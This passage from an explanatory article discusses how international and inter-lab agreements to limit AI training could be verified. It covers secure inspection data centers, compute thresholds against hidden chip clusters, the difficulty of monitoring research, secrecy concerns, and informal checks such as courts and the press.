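2. The lab later sends the data, the program and saved versions of the model to a secure data center that both sides oversee.
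3. Computers there confirm that the material matches the codes, then repeat parts of the training to see whether they get the same result.
4. The inspectors compare the compute that the declared work needed with what the chips could have done, using power measurements. A large gap suggests undeclared work.
5. Only the verdict leaves the building.

Two American labs could replace the jointly run data center with an evaluator they both trust. The United States and China would first have to agree on where to build the data center and who would guard it. Researchers also have to prevent developers from preparing fake records that pass the test. Even a perfect system would miss any chips it didn't cover. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which proposes recording all traffic between a data center and the outside world, does not cover undeclared chips.

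### How a hidden cluster catches up

The compute used in a training run equals the number of chips multiplied by each chip's peak speed, the share of that speed it achieves, and the length of the run. Suppose an agreement bans runs above 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second that achieves 40% of it delivers 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. A hidden site with 100,000 such chips would reach the limit in about 145 days.

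A secret site with 10,000 of the same chips would need about four years to match the original model. But algorithms keep improving, so developers need less compute each year to reach the same level of ability. If the compute needed falls to a third each year, it falls to a ninth after two years, and a hidden site that started training then could match the original model in about 160 days.

| Hidden chips | Time needed today | Starting in two years | Starting in four years |
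|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 145 days | 16 days | 2 days |
| 10,000 | 4 years | 160 days | 18 days |
| 1,000 | 40 years | 4.4 years | 180 days |

Threefold is the low end of the range Barnett reports, and the high end is 60-fold a year. After one year at the 60-fold rate, the site with 10,000 chips could match the original model in 24 days.

A fixed compute threshold becomes weaker each year. To keep banning equally capable models, the limit of 5 × 10^26 would have to fall to about 5.6 × 10^25 after two years and 6 × 10^24 after four. Inspectors today could concentrate on sites with at least 10,000 chips, which satellites have a fair chance of finding, but in four years they would also have to look for sites with 1,000 chips, which satellites would probably miss.

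A stricter limit is safer if everyone obeys it but harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten list proposals to ban training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. On the example's assumptions, 10,000 hidden chips would take nearly eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP but only three days to reach 10^24. The lower limit comes from MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which would also monitor clusters of more than 16 H100s. Sixteen chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the low monitoring threshold makes sense, but inspectors would have to find some very small sites.

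The example also suggests that a long pause is harder to protect against cheating than a slower pace of development. Legal labs stop improving during a pause, while the hidden site catches up and may overtake them. If the labs only slow down, they keep improving and can use the same algorithmic advances as the hidden site on far more chips. A hidden cluster that matched a two-year-old model might then matter much less, provided the legal limit had risen enough by then.

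Baker and colleagues doubt that anyone could enforce a fixed limit on capability indefinitely. They would use verification to monitor the most advanced models, so that people had time to prepare defences before the same abilities spread. Such an agreement could succeed even if it eventually became unenforceable, as long as governments used the time well.

### Why research is harder to check than training

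Governments could slow this erosion by restricting research into better algorithms. Barnett thinks they would probably need some such restrictions to hold back AI for more than a few months. MIRI's draft treaty would restrict this research, along with research into better chips and ways of training outside monitored sites. But research is much harder to monitor than a large training run.

A large training run occupies thousands of chips for months, but much research needs very little equipment. Scher cites a study that found researchers developed about half of the algorithmic advances behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. He knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. Some compute limits would still help. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need bigger and more visible tests.

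AI-driven research is even harder to check because it doesn't have to involve training. A finished model can write code or design experiments while running on only a few chips. Kimpson's monitor would help little because it classifies running a model as permitted work. An inspector would have to read the model's output to know whether it was helping a customer or developing a new AI model.

Secret research is easier to detect when humans do it than when AI systems do. Scher estimates that at most tens of thousands of people are important to frontier research, and a secret program that hired many of them might attract attention. If AI systems do most of the work, a few people could direct many copies. But inspectors could monitor AI systems more closely than people without raising the same legal and moral objections.

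Scher lists 28 possible checks on research. One is to have an AI system read all of a lab's code and report only forbidden work, so that inspectors never see the code. Inspectors would still need to know that the lab had submitted everything and that nobody could fool the AI reviewer. Another check is to test new models for improvements that the declared research can't explain. This might reveal a violation, but only after the lab had benefited from it.

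To check compliance with the waiting period that Amodei wants the law to impose, someone has to know when a lab first used a new model for research. An evaluator with good access to internal records could find this out at Anthropic or OpenAI, but could hardly do so at a Chinese lab under present conditions. Amodei concedes that limits on the inputs to AI development may be "gameable", according to The New Indian Express.

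### Trade secrets and military secrets

Any inspection reveals information that the other side may be able to use. Between OpenAI and Anthropic, the main danger is that a rival would learn how to build a better model. A shared evaluator reduces this danger. If the evaluator leaks information, the lab it belongs to can sue, and the harm is mostly commercial. The labs still have reason to be careful, because a training method could be worth a fortune and a rival that learned it would still know it after a lawsuit.

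Inspections to check compliance between the United States and China could also expose military and intelligence work. Inspectors might learn which systems a data center supports, how to break into them, or where to aim a missile. Baker and colleagues note that the Cold War superpowers told each other where their nuclear bases were, even though this could help the other side target them. Baker and colleagues also think information about who owns chips is much less sensitive than what the chips do, so chip inventories should be easier to negotiate than checks on training runs.

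Military data centers are the hardest to check. Barnett warns that governments may refuse to let inspectors enter them or even count their chips. Exempting these sites would leave an obvious place to hide a forbidden program. Suspicion would remain even if neither government was cheating, because an honest government would still have to prove that its secret sites contained no such program. American labs that work for the Pentagon have a similar problem on a smaller scale, since a private evaluator might not be allowed to see that work.

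Inspectors also need to keep their tests secret. A test of whether a model can help design a biological weapon may contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer that sees the questions in advance can train the model to pass. The jointly run data center that Harack proposes would hide the model from the inspectors and the test from the developer. Harack and colleagues also advise governments to keep ordinary AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment. Governments could do this now, without an agreement, and it would make later inspections less intrusive.

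### Courts, staff movement and the press

Western labs may not need some of these technical tools to check each other's compliance. A court can make a lab hand over documents, employees move between companies, and reporters look for broken promises. American labs also have less to fear from a rival's cheating than governments do, so they can accept a lower chance of detecting it. This makes it easier for them to try an agreement before the tools are ready.

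These informal checks work best on large, flagrant violations. A secret training run on 100,000 chips would involve many employees and suppliers, any of whom might talk. But only a few people might know that a lab had used a new model for research three weeks early.

The checks are also slow and can work against one another. Employees who change jobs may know whether their old company kept an agreement, but they might keep quiet for fear of a lawsuit like xAI's, which accuses OpenAI of obtaining trade secrets through its hiring. A lawsuit over a broken pacing agreement could take years, too long to stop a rival from pulling ahead.

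Baker and colleagues list reports that AI companies broke promises to invest in safety, rushed products out and suppressed whistleblowers. The public learned of these problems, which suggests that informal checks can detect them, but the threat of exposure evidently didn't prevent them.

Informal checks are even worse at showing that a lab has behaved well. If no employee has complained and no reporter has found anything, a rival may be complying or may have hidden a violation. This lack of evidence may not be enough to persuade a lab to slow down. OpenAI complained that it couldn't see its rivals' safety standards, even with American courts, a mobile workforce and a free press to help.
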